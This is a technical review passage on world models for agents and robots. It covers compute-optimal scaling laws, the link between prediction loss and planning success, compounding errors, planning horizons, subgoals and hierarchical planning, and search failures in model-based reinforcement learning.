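$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The other two terms are the losses due to a model that is too small and to data that is too scarce. If $C = 6ND$, the lowest loss for a fixed $C$ occurs where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, which gives

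$$N_{opt} \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \qquad D_{opt} \propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If loss falls faster with data than with model size, model size should grow faster than the dataset as the compute budget grows. Fixing a shortage of data then takes less of the extra compute, so most of it should go to making the model larger.

A third approach fixes a few compute budgets and trains models of several sizes at each. Plotting loss against size gives a U-shaped curve, whose lowest point marks the best size for that budget. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the best sizes this way and fits a straight line through their logarithms.

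Estimates of the best model size for a given compute budget can depend on which parameters are counted. In the first widely used scaling law for language models, recounted in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), model size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$ and data as $C^{0.27}$. Two years later, DeepMind's study of its Chinchilla model found that the two should grow equally. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) describes this as a refinement of the balance between size and data that does not overturn the power laws. But for a hundredfold increase in budget, the model should be 29 times larger under the older law and 10 times larger under the newer one. Pearce and colleagues attribute most of this discrepancy to the older study's omission of embedding parameters from its count.

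Developers use these scaling laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), for example, fits them to models of driving video to estimate what loss a 9-billion-parameter model could reach and how many passes over the data it would need.

### World models of human play

Pearce and colleagues were the first to fit compute-optimal laws to world models, in a 2024 preprint that became an ICML conference paper in 2025. Their main dataset is 8.6 years of human play (1.63 billion frames at ten frames a second) from *Bleeding Edge*, a combat game for two teams of four. A frozen image encoder turns each frame into a grid of discrete tokens, each roughly representing the colour and texture of one patch. Another 16 tokens record the player's controller input. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to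 predict the next frame's tokens from the preceding frames and actions.

Pearce and colleagues used two encoders. With 256 tokens per image, a reconstructed frame shows most of what matters in the game but loses details such as an enemy's health bar. With 540 tokens it is sharper. The best model size grew as $C^{0.49}$ in the first case and $C^{0.62}$ in the second. For a hundredfold increase in compute, this means

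$$100^{0.49} \approx 9.5 \qquad\qquad 100^{0.62} \approx 17$$

With 256 tokens per image, the best use of 100 times as much compute is to make the model about 9.5 times larger and train it on about 10.5 times as much data. With 540 tokens, the model should be about 17 times larger and the dataset not quite six times larger. The estimate for 540 tokens is less certain. When Pearce and colleagues fitted the formula for $L(N, D)$ instead of the frontier, the exponent relating model size to compute was 0.52 for the 256-token encoder, close to the original figure, but 0.78 for the 540-token encoder, which would mean a model 36 times larger.

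The two experiments also differed in training data, encoder design and image resolution. The 256-token models learned from only a subset of the data, about 1.1 years of play on a single map. A test on robot data isolates the effect of token count better. Pearce and colleagues used 14 days of recordings of people operating a robot arm to train five encoders, with 16 to 256 tokens per image, and five small world models for each encoder. The exponent rose with the number of tokens. Text models showed the same pattern, with an exponent of 0.66 when each token was a single character and 0.44 when tokens were longer pieces of words. The reason is unclear. Less compression should make each token easier to predict, which reduces the need for both parameters and data, but Pearce and colleagues could not say which need would shrink more.

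The law for 256 tokens held in a test beyond the range of the fit. Pearce and colleagues trained a model of 894 million parameters with ten times the compute of the earlier runs, and at 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs its size and data volume were close to the predicted optimum. By $C = 6ND$, the model had processed about 295 billion tokens at that point, or three passes over the single-map data. Another tenfold increase in compute would require about ten passes. Work on language models suggests that about four passes do little harm, so under this law a shortage of fresh data would limit scaling before compute did.

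The best size also depends on what the network predicts. When the same transformer learned to predict the player's next action from 540-token images, its best size at 10¹⁹ FLOPs was 11 million parameters, a tenth of the world model's, and grew as compute to the power 0.32. One reason is that only 16 of every 556 tokens provide a training signal. A version that received each image as a single vector had an exponent of 0.66. A planning agent's policy and world model therefore need not grow at the same rate. For a transformer that forecasts the movements of road users, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports a size exponent of 0.63.

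### RoboJEPA: robot world models up to 8 billion parameters

The largest study on robots is *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which extends the approach of V-JEPA 2-AC. A frozen encoder turns camera images into features, and a predictor estimates the next features from the past ones and the robot's action. Zholus and colleagues trained predictors of eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, all with the same encoder. The training data combine 23 datasets from 12 robot platforms, including single arms, two-armed machines and humanoids. They contain 15,022 hours of video covering 6,692 hours of recorded actions.

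Whether the predictor could be scaled up depended on the encoder. With the older V-JEPA 2 encoder, predictors above a certain size often collapsed, and adding data made training unstable. Switching to the newer V-JEPA 2.1 encoder fixed this. The two encoders are about equally good at classifying images, but the newer one is much better at tasks that need detail at every point of the image, such as estimating depth. Zholus and colleagues suspect that this advantage explains the improvement.

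They measured error on scenes not used in training, with data from a real robot arm (the DROID dataset) and a simulated kitchen (RoboCasa). The predictor is given the opening view and the recorded actions and predicts the features of the next nine steps. The error is the average distance between the predicted and real features. They also counted every operation instead of estimating compute with $6ND$. This matters because the largest predictor has about 380 times as many parameters as the smallest, but a training step takes only about 196 times as much compute.

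An ordinary power law did not extrapolate well, so Zholus and colleagues let the exponent itself change with compute:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\,\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

The fit to models of up to 2 billion parameters gave these values:

| Test scenes | $E$ | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID (real robot) | 0.218 | 1.91 | 0.0231 |
| RoboCasa (simulation) | 0.171 | 1.76 | 0.0211 |

Although $\alpha$ is positive, the error falls with compute because the slope on logarithmic axes, $\alpha - 2\gamma \ln C$, is negative at these budgets. For DROID, the error above the floor $E$ shrinks roughly as $C^{-0.2}$ near 10²⁰ FLOPs and as $C^{-0.4}$ near 10²². Zholus and colleagues did not fit a law for the best model size, and the few sizes they mention for particular budgets are too coarse to derive one. RoboJEPA therefore can't confirm or contradict the model-size exponents of 0.49 and 0.62.

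Zholus and colleagues checked the extrapolation by comparing the fitted curve with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The curve missed their results by an average of 0.0006 on DROID and 0.0014 on RoboCasa, against 0.0020 and 0.0037 for the ordinary power law. On DROID the two curves are almost identical up to 10²² FLOPs, where both give an error of about 0.234. Beyond that, the ordinary law keeps falling towards 0.182, while the new curve flattens towards 0.218. The large models followed the new curve. The test is somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the curve's formula from four candidates by how well each matched these same large models. Testing it on an even larger model would be a cleaner check.

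The flattening means that scaling this recipe further would bring little improvement. By the fitted curve, the largest run on DROID ended less than 0.01 above the floor. Zholus and colleagues attribute the flattening to repeated data and expect further progress to need more varied robot experience, not only more parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 768 short clips. At roughly three seconds per clip, that is about 200,000 hours of footage, or more than a dozen passes over the training video.

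Ordinary compute-optimal laws do not cover this situation, because they assume fresh data. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, distinguish the number of unique examples $D$ from the total number processed $T$, and build their law on the sum

$$\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + c\,\frac{N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}$$

The last term represents overfitting, which gets worse as the model grows and better as unique data grows. With unlimited training the middle term vanishes, and the best size is

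$$N^* = \left(\frac{\alpha a}{\gamma c}\, D^{\delta}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\gamma)}$$

The largest useful model size, $N^*$, depends only on the amount of unique data. Beyond $N^*$, a larger model does worse however much compute it gets. In a test on recognizing handwritten digits from 60,000 images, Bryant and Liu found an $N^*$ of around 250,000 parameters. They tested the law on images, text and a physics simulation but not on world models that take actions as input, so nobody knows where $N^*$ lies for robot data.

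### Whether lower error made robots plan better

Zholus and colleagues also used the predictors to plan towards a goal image, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. In simulation, planning began to succeed at the simplest task, moving the gripper to a target position, with predictors trained on about 10²⁰ FLOPs. Doing the same while holding an object took about 3 × 10²⁰. Scores on both tasks improved with more compute but soon levelled off.

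Lower prediction error did not reliably mean better planning on a task where a kitchen appliance blocked the direct path. Error had fallen steadily with compute, but smaller models often beat larger ones on this task, and the 300-million-parameter predictor did better than the one with a billion. Zholus and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch with training, in which the models predicted only two steps from their own output, while the planner needed five. They repeated the final phase of training with ten predicted steps and some higher-resolution images. At 8 billion parameters, each training step in that phase then took about 3.3 times as much compute, but above roughly 10²¹ FLOPs the new version gave lower error for the same total compute.

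After this change, the score on the obstacle task rose with compute. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters still got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. The ability to get around it developed between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs. No model pushed an object to a target with less than about 10²² FLOPs. The new phase also lowered the fitted floor $E$, so $E$ depends on the training recipe and isn't a fixed property of the robot's environment. Because the rollouts and the resolution changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

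On a real robot arm, the success rates were as follows, with about 30 attempts per figure:

| Predictor size | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 50 million | 30% | 8% | 13% |
| 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

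Grasping and lifting clearly improved. With so few attempts, each figure has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so the gain on pick and place could be chance. Each row uses the checkpoint with the most training compute at that size, so the table shows the combined effect of size and training.

A compute-optimal law counts the compute used for training but not for search. On the real arm, the planner tries 4,096 action sequences in each of at least 10 rounds, five steps ahead, which takes about 205,000 forward passes per plan. At two operations per parameter for each of about 600 tokens, a plan with the 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Zholus and colleagues connect the robot to a GPU cluster to reduce planning time to several seconds. About 46,000 plans use as much compute as the largest training run, and one attempt at a task takes 10 plans. For a robot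 in regular use, the model that makes the best use of total compute is therefore smaller than the one that minimizes loss for the training budget, and it should be trained for longer.

### World models made from language models

The right size for a world model depends strongly on what it has to simulate, as text environments show. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to act as the environment. Given the history and an agent's latest action, the model writes what happens next and whether the task is complete. The training data were mostly records of GPT-4o acting in the real environments.

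Li, Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on between 1,000 and 160,000 trajectories. Accuracy in three rule-governed environments (household chores, school science experiments and text adventures) stopped improving at around 20,000 trajectories. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it improved up to about 70,000. In StableToolBench, where the model has to imitate the responses of many software tools, it was still improving at 160,000. Similarly, a model of about 1.5 billion parameters captured most of the behavior of the rule-governed environments, while larger models kept improving in the other two.

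With the standard amount of data for each environment, the model predicted 99.9% of next states exactly in the household environment, 79% in WebShop and 49% in StableToolBench. Li, Wang and colleagues varied data and model size separately and did not look for the best split of compute between them, so these results are not compute-optimal. They show that adding parameters or trajectories can improve predictions a good deal in one environment and not at all in another, so a world model for varied, open-ended settings would have to be large enough for the hardest of them.

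World models that predicted single steps accurately also stayed accurate over longer sequences in environments with fixed rules. Li, Wang and colleagues let agents complete tasks inside the world model, replayed the same actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate by that of agents working there directly. The ratio was 0.96 for household chores and 0.67 for WebShop, where the errors came mostly from search results the model invented. When the model started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to almost 1. Making the model larger so that it can learn a shop's catalogue is inefficient if the agent can look the catalogue up.

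The WebShop model still helped all seven agents. An agent can't undo a purchase, so Li, Wang and colleagues let it simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the model predicted success. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two of these checks, but only to 26% with up to fifty, another case in which using a learned model more gave worse results.

### Prediction loss as a stand-in for control

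All the size exponents for world models are based on prediction loss. A long-standing objection is that loss is a poor guide to how well an agent will act. A model can lower its loss by predicting textures and backgrounds better while still mispredicting the contact between a robot's gripper and a cup that determines whether the task succeeds.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge earlier reports that loss correlates only weakly with performance, but reply that those studies trained repeatedly on small, fixed datasets, where overfitting distorts the loss. They expect a close relationship when there is enough data to avoid overfitting, and they offer two sets of correlations as evidence. One comes from reanalyzing earlier experiments on Atari games and the dungeon game NetHack, where the correlation between loss and game score was stronger than −0.94 in every environment. But the networks in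 those experiments were imitating an expert's actions, so the result applies to policies, not world models.

The other set does concern world models. Pearce and colleagues generated 1,024 ten-second videos from each of a series of checkpoints and compared them with the real recordings. Loss correlated at 0.77 and 0.83 with two standard measures of how far the generated video departs from the real one. Lower loss therefore went with better video, but no agent planned with these models, so the experiment did not test whether lower loss also goes with better control.

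In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a larger model can have a lower loss than a smaller one and still predict less accurately. They trained video models to show a small Rubik's Cube going through nine given moves with only three faces in view, so the models had to keep track of hidden stickers. After 1.5 million training videos, a model with 1 billion parameters had a lower loss than one with 70 million, but it got all the visible stickers right in only 3.7% of the frames that followed a move, against 41% for the smaller model. With much more training, the large model reached 84%. Lower loss generally went with higher accuracy within any one model, but it did not reliably predict accuracy across sizes, and a compute-optimal law relies on loss to compare sizes.

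In the same experiment, the model size needed depended heavily on the form of the prediction. When Guo and colleagues had a network predict sticker colours directly instead of generating video, 2.8 million parameters were enough for 94% accuracy after 20 moves, with about 1/400 of the large video model's compute.

For robots, the evidence that larger world models improve planning is mixed. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports that prediction improved with model size, data and training time. Planning on robot data also improved with training time, but model size mattered mainly for one of two model variants, and more data had no significant effect. One possible reason is that the test tasks were too simple to need better predictions. In another case, a predictor was made 81 times larger with no increase in how far ahead it planned.

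RoboJEPA provides the strongest support for using loss as a proxy for planning success, partly because its planner picks actions using the same distance between features that the predictor learns to minimize. Its test error also comes from multi-step rollouts like those used in planning. Yet success on the obstacle task tracked this error only after training matched the way the planner used the model. The exponents of 0.49 and 0.62 come from single-step prediction of game images, which is less similar to planning. None of these studies measured how the best model size for planning success grows with compute.

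## How far ahead a learned model can plan

Most scaling laws for world models describe how well a model predicts the next frame, but a planner chains many predictions, so early errors carry forward and new ones add to them. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists these compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges. Several experiments from 2026 found that they were not the main limit on how far ahead an agent could plan, because planners failed on distant goals while their predictions were still good.

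### How errors compound

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits the damage these errors can do. Suppose an agent follows the same policy for $H$ steps in the real environment and in its model. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model predicts rewards correctly, but at every step it puts a share $\epsilon$ of the probability on the wrong next states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare the standard bound on the difference in total reward with a tighter one of their own:

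$$\text{standard:}\ \ \frac{\epsilon H(H-1)}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{tight:}\ \ H - \frac{1-(1-\epsilon)^H}{\epsilon}$$

The standard bound assumes that misplaced probability simply adds up, to $\epsilon$ after one step, $2\epsilon$ after two, and so on. With an error of 1% per step, it counts more than all of the probability as misplaced once the agent has taken over 100 steps. Lobel and Parr track the share that is still right. Each step keeps at least $1-\epsilon$ of it, so at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. For the same 1% error, the two bounds are:

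| Steps | Largest possible total reward | Standard bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,247.5 | 400.7 |

Going from 5 to 50 steps raises the possible error about a hundredfold, because an early mistake affects all the later rewards. At 500 steps, the standard bound is more than twice the largest reward the agent could get, so it is uninformative. The tight bound is 80% of that reward. Lobel and Parr prove that errors can get this large, using a model in which the agent keeps slipping from a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step into a state that gives none. Few real models err so consistently in one direction, so actual errors are usually smaller than the bound. An agent that chooses the policy that looks best in its model can lose up to twice the error bound.

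A planner like TD-MPC2's stops after $H$ steps and relies on a value function for the rest. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound for this case, which *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) writes as

$$J^* - J_H \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\,C + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H \xi\,\right]$$

The left side is the reward the planner loses compared with the best policy. $C$ is the contribution of the model's errors over the $H$ steps, $\epsilon_p$ is how far the search falls short of the best plan, and $\xi$ is the largest error in the value function. A longer rollout raises $C$ but makes the planner depend less on the value function. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, the total factor multiplying $\xi$ falls from 132 for five steps to 12 for fifty. Even with a perfect model, where $C$ is zero, the planner can fail because of a poor search or a misleading value estimate at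 the end of the rollout.

### Measuring the plannable range

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how far ahead a world model can tell good actions from bad ones. They built world models on five frozen visual encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1, and tested them on sixteen tasks from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects.

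At several points in an expert's successful demonstration, the world model imagined the outcome of the expert's next five steps, and of 100 random alternatives. The target was the state that the expert reached $L$ steps later. Each action sequence $a$ received the score

$$J_L(a) = \min_{1 \le k \le 5}\left[\,1 - \cos\!\left(\hat z_{t+k}(a),\, z_{t+L}\right)\right]$$

where $\hat z$ is an imagined latent state and $z$ is the encoded target. The score is the closest that the imagined states come to the target, and lower is better. Alrasheed and colleagues defined the plannable range as the largest tested $L$ at which, on average, no more than 10 of the 100 random sequences beat the expert's.

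On four door and drawer tasks, the range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to complete each of the sixteen tasks, typically about 33. On six individual tasks, the range reached 20 steps, the furthest tested, but the model still could not rank actions reliably when the target was the completed task. On recordings of a real robot arm, the range was at most five steps, or one second of movement.

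Alrasheed and colleagues made the predictor 81 times larger, from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters. Its predictions improved, but the planning range stayed at ten steps. (RoboJEPA's larger predictors did learn to get around an obstacle, but only after a change in training.) Training on the model's own predictions extended the range up to a point. With V-JEPA 2.1, a predictor trained one step at a time had a range of five steps, and one trained on five-step rollouts had a range of ten. Training on twenty-step rollouts did not extend it further.

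Rolling the model out all the way to the target did extend the range. With a twenty-step rollout and a target twenty steps away, the expert's actions scored better than all 100 random sequences every time. This held for both the predictor trained on five-step rollouts and the one trained on twenty-step rollouts. However, random actions are easy to beat. When the alternatives were altered copies of the expert's actions, between 2% and 25% of them scored better than the original, depending on how small the alterations were.

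Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly. The planner still predicted five steps at a time. When the target was always five steps ahead, the success rate rose from 76% with the learned model to 92% with the simulator, but when the target was twenty steps ahead, it barely changed, from 40% to 41%. The comparison is not exact, because the simulator's planner measured the true distance of the hand and objects from the target, while the learned model's planner compared latent states.

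### Why distance to the goal misleads

These planners assume that a good plan ends closer to the goal than a bad one. That assumption fails when progress requires a detour. Suppose a robot has to move a cup from its left to a plate on its right. The goal image shows the gripper and the cup at the plate, so the scene looks less like that image as the empty gripper moves towards the cup, and more like it as the gripper moves towards the plate. If the rollout is long enough to include fetching the cup, the detour scores better. If the rollout is short, the planner sends the gripper straight to the plate without the cup.

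Alrasheed and colleagues saw an effect this strong in a drawer-closing task. With a five-step rollout and a target twenty steps away, 75% of random sequences scored better than the expert's, which is worse than chance, but none did when the rollout was twenty steps long.

Detours are only part of the explanation, because the distance to the target fell almost steadily along most of the expert's demonstrations. A distant target also makes short plans hard to tell apart, since none of them changes the distance much. On one task, the best random sequence scored 40% better than the average when the target was five steps away, but only 3% better at twenty steps. Small prediction errors are then enough to change how the plans rank.

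Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, traced another planner's failure to how it scored plans. Singh tested a reproduction of LeWM in TwoRoom, an environment with two rooms connected by a door. The planner, which predicted 25 steps ahead, reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

The fault was in the squared distance between latent states, which the planner was trying to minimize, rather than in the model's predictions. Singh found that the model's error after 25 steps was 9% as large as the error from assuming that nothing moves, and after 75 steps it was still only 19% as large. Singh also encoded pairs of positions and compared their latent distance with their true distance. The average latent distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150. Far from the goal, the agent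 could therefore improve its score by moving away. In 26 of the 37 failures with distant goals, it ended up farther from the goal than it had started.

Yet the latent state contained the information the planner needed, since a linear formula could recover the agent's position from it almost perfectly. Better prediction also didn't ensure a better score. Among the trained versions Singh compared, the one with the largest one-step error (0.83) reached 80% of the distant goals, while the one with the smallest (0.12) reached 26%. Each version came from a single training run in a toy environment, so this is weak evidence of a general pattern. Similarly, *ATM* (2026) reports that planning success on three tasks depended less on prediction loss than on how clearly a change in latent state showed which action caused it.

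### When prediction error is the cause

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a test in *Search or Scoring?* to find out why a particular plan failed. They took short segments from demonstrations and made each segment's final state the goal, so the demonstrated actions were a known solution and the goal lay within the planner's rollout. Whenever the planner failed, they scored the known solution with the planner's scoring rule. If it scored better than every plan the search had tried, the failure came from the search, because the planner would have chosen the solution if it had found it. If a plan the search had tried scored at least as well, the failure came from the scoring.

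On PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, search caused 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with a similar model. On Wall, where an agent has to find a door, search caused 19 of 25 failures. *IMWM* (2026) also reports search failures. Replacing the learned predictor with the real environment barely improved planning, and made it worse on one task.

All 67 of DINO-WM's failures on Meta-World were due to wrong scores, which Jia and colleagues traced to errors in the model's predictions rather than to the scoring rule. When they applied the rule to the states that the plans actually led to, it ranked a random success above a random failure 94% of the time. When they applied it to the model's predictions, the figure was 54%, which is close to guessing. The known solutions reached the goal exactly, so their true distance from it was zero, but the model predicted an average distance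 of 0.58 for them and only 0.32 for the plans that the search preferred. Prediction error was also decisive for two models trained on real-robot data and tested in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen.

The right fix depends on which part is failing. Quadrupling the amount of search raised the number of PushT tasks that DINO-WM solved from 62 to 70 out of 96, but on Meta-World the number fell from 45 to 43 out of 112. Jia and colleagues also degraded the PushT predictor by storing its parameters with fewer bits. In a set of development tasks, scoring caused 22% of DINO-WM's failures at full precision and 91% at 4 bits, with the same environment and planner.

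These results are consistent with those of Alrasheed and colleagues, because the two studies placed the goal at different distances. The planner fails even with perfect predictions if the goal is well beyond the rollout, but prediction accuracy matters once the goal is within reach. This may also explain why the learned model did worse than the simulator (76% against 92%) when targets were five steps away.

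### Planning one step at a time

In 2021, a commenter used the example of buying cucumbers to contrast these agents with the brain, which can plan at several levels of abstraction and can build and change those levels as it goes. A person who wants cucumbers first decides to go to the shop, then to take the bus, and only later how to step onto it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that long-term planning requires a different unit of planning rather than longer rollouts.

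Intermediate goals, or subgoals, help partly by reducing the number of plans to search. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans. Three subgoals divide the task into four stretches of five steps, each with 10⁵ possible plans, for a total of 400,000. This only works if the subgoals lie on a workable route and the agent can reach each one from the last.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested several remedies on all sixteen tasks. In what they call pure imagination, the planner sees the first image and then works only from its own predictions. With replanning, it observes the real outcome after every step. In every row except the last, the planner aims for an image of the completed task.

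| Steps imagined | Replanning from observations | Compute per decision | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 1× | 23% |
| 5 | Yes | 1× | 30% |
| 30 | No | 6× | 36% |
| 30 | Yes | 1× | 47% |
| 30 | Yes | 6× | 52% |
| 5, with expert subgoals five steps ahead | Yes | 1× | 76% |

Replanning helped little when rollouts were short, because knowing the exact current state does not fix a misleading score. Longer rollouts helped more, even when the planner tried fewer plans to keep compute constant. Nearby subgoals gave by far the largest gain, but that gain also depended on the trained model. In a smaller test with the same subgoals, the trained model reached 76% and an untrained one reached 0.8%.

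Longer rollouts also stop helping beyond some distance. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), DINO-WM's planner simulated every step to the goal on PushT. It succeeded in 84% of cases with goals 25 steps away, 55% at 50 steps and 17% at 75. Prediction error and the number of possible plans both grow with rollout length, and this test doesn't separate their effects. Increasing the model from 44 to 98 million parameters lowered success to 35% at 50 steps and 15% at 75.

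### Scores that measure progress

Instead of looking further ahead, a planner can use a better score. Singh kept the TwoRoom model as it was and changed only the quantity that the planner minimized. One replacement decoded the agent's position and measured its distance from the goal. Another was a small network that predicted the number of steps to the goal. Singh trained it on pairs of frames from the same episode, using the number of steps between them as the label. The success rates for goals 100 steps away, with 50 episodes each, were:

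| Score | Reproduced LeWM | Original LeWM weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Predicted steps to the goal | 98% | 34% |

The planner for the reproduced model did as well at 100 steps as at 25 when it used the predicted number of steps as its score, although it still imagined only 25 steps ahead. The score also reflected the wall between rooms. For positions the same straight-line distance apart, the score was 24% higher when they were in different rooms than when they were in the same room, while the squared latent distance was 4% lower.

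On the original weights, the learned score did much worse than the simpler one. The original model's predictions were less accurate, so the imagined states differed more from the real frames used to train the small network. The network's error was 74% larger on imagined states than on real frames. Training it on imagined states as well cut this gap to 11%, and the 34% success rate in the table was measured after that change. Alrasheed and colleagues also trained networks to score progress on Meta-World, but these networks worked no better than cosine distance. A prediction of the steps remaining is a kind of value function, so search can exploit its errors just as it exploits overestimated values.

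These results weaken the objection that planning in small steps cannot scale, but the clearest success so far is in a test environment with only two rooms and one door.

### Who supplies the subgoals

The subgoals that raised success to 76% came from an expert who had already solved the same episode. The planner found the point in the expert's demonstration that most resembled the current state and aimed for the state five steps later. This shows that the planner can use the world model to follow a good route, but an agent facing a new task has no such demonstration. Alrasheed and colleagues leave open the problem of finding subgoals without an expert.

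A demonstration can also guide the agent through a policy that proposes a few plausible actions, and the agent then uses the world model to choose among them. When Alrasheed and colleagues used their world model to choose among eight proposals from a robot policy, success rose from 65% to 77%. The choice still relied on expert subgoals, and the combination succeeded only 6% of the time on tasks with new objects or movements.

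HWM, the system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, generates its own subgoals. It adds a coarse world model to the usual fine one. The coarse model learns from stretches of robot video up to four seconds long. A separate network compresses all the small movements between two moments into a macro-action, a summary of four numbers. To plan, HWM searches for two macro-actions whose predicted end state is closest to the goal image. The predicted state after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal, and HWM uses the fine model to plan ordinary movements towards it. HWM replans at both levels after every action.

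This handles detours, because the coarse plan can cover fetching the cup as well as delivering it. It also reduces compounding error. The fine model was more accurate for predictions up to one second ahead, but beyond 1.5 seconds a single prediction from the coarse model was more accurate than a chain of predictions from the fine one.

On a real robot arm with a single goal image, the fine model alone, which has the design of V-JEPA 2-AC, never picked up an object and put it in place. HWM succeeded in 70% of trials with a cup and 60% with a box. When a person supplied an image of the grasp as a subgoal, the fine model alone succeeded in 80% of trials with either object. The fine model could therefore already predict well enough, and HWM provided most of the benefit of the human subgoal. On PushT, HWM raised success from 17% to 61% for goals 75 steps away, and it needed as little as a third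 of the compute to reach a given success rate.

Adding a coarse level does not always help. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to LeWM without retraining it. On PushT, the success rate fell from 53% to 39% for goals 50 steps away, and from 18% to 15% for goals 75 steps away. When the agent used true future states from the data as subgoals, it succeeded 73% of the time at 50 steps, so the generated subgoals were the problem.

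The search had found macro-actions unlike any in the training data. The coarse model predicted that they would lead almost exactly to the goal, with an error of 0.011, compared with 0.216 for the macro-actions in real demonstrations. But the error at the intermediate subgoal was 0.347 instead of 0.081. Caselli and colleagues then kept the search close to macro-actions from the training data, which raised success to 49% at 50 steps and 33% at 75. Keeping the initial subgoals instead of choosing new ones along the way gave 64% at 50 steps but only 22% at 75. HWM also limits its search to the range of macro-actions seen in training. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) replaces the high-level search with a network trained to guide the coarse model towards the goal.

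HWM therefore answers part of the 2021 objection, because it shows that a learned model can plan at more than one level and find useful subgoals without an expert. But its designers fixed the number of levels and the time span of each, and it learns from moments picked at random or at regular intervals, whether or not these mark natural stages of a task. By contrast, a person going out to buy cucumbers can invent a new intermediate goal if the shop is closed. HWM also needs an image of the finished task, and its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A twenty-minute trip to the shop lasts 300 times as long as the longest stretch of video from which its robot model learned.

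## Why search can fail even when the model is accurate

A planner that scored its plans by their distance from a far-off goal still failed with a perfect simulator. TD-MPC2 and MuZero instead use a learned value function, which should account for what happens after the rollout ends. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found that search can make this kind of agent worse too, and that the model's accuracy does not predict when it will.

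### Too many plans

Chang and colleagues start with a planner that has an exact model of the dynamics and the exact value of every state. The agent stands at the start of a chain of states and has $A$ possible actions. One action moves it forward, and all the others send it to a dead state that it can never leave. The only reward is at the end of the chain. The planner samples $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions, scores each by its rewards plus the value of its last state, and picks the best.

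A sequence scores above zero only if all $n$ actions are right, which is true of one sequence in $A^n$. The chance of finding at least one such sequence is therefore

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 random samples, the probability that at least one sample is the correct action sequence is 0.63 for three steps, about 0.01 for five, and about $10^{-7}$ for ten. Looking further ahead makes the planner worse, even though every prediction is correct. An agent that looked one step ahead would choose correctly, because the value function already identifies the right action. Longer rollouts help when the score at the end of a short one is misleading, but if the value function is good, they only make the search more likely to fail.

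A learned policy makes the search much easier. The planner that Chang and colleagues took from TD-MPC2 draws 24 of its 512 sequences from the policy. If the policy picks the right action half of the time, the chance that at least one of the 24 sequences is entirely right is 96% for three steps, the length of TD-MPC2's own rollouts, but only 2% for ten. If the policy is right 90% of the time, at least one ten-step sequence is almost certain to be right. TD-MPC2 also refines its samples over several rounds, but in the chain this can't help until some sequence scores above zero. MuZero's tree search is less exposed, because it evaluates every state that it adds to the tree and would detect the first correct step.

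### The same search, opposite results

To find out what determines whether search helps in practice, Chang and colleagues compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, an agent with a similar architecture. MR.Q learns to predict the next latent state and the reward only to improve its internal representation of the situation. It chooses actions directly from its policy, without search. The researchers trained each agent with and without TD-MPC2's search.

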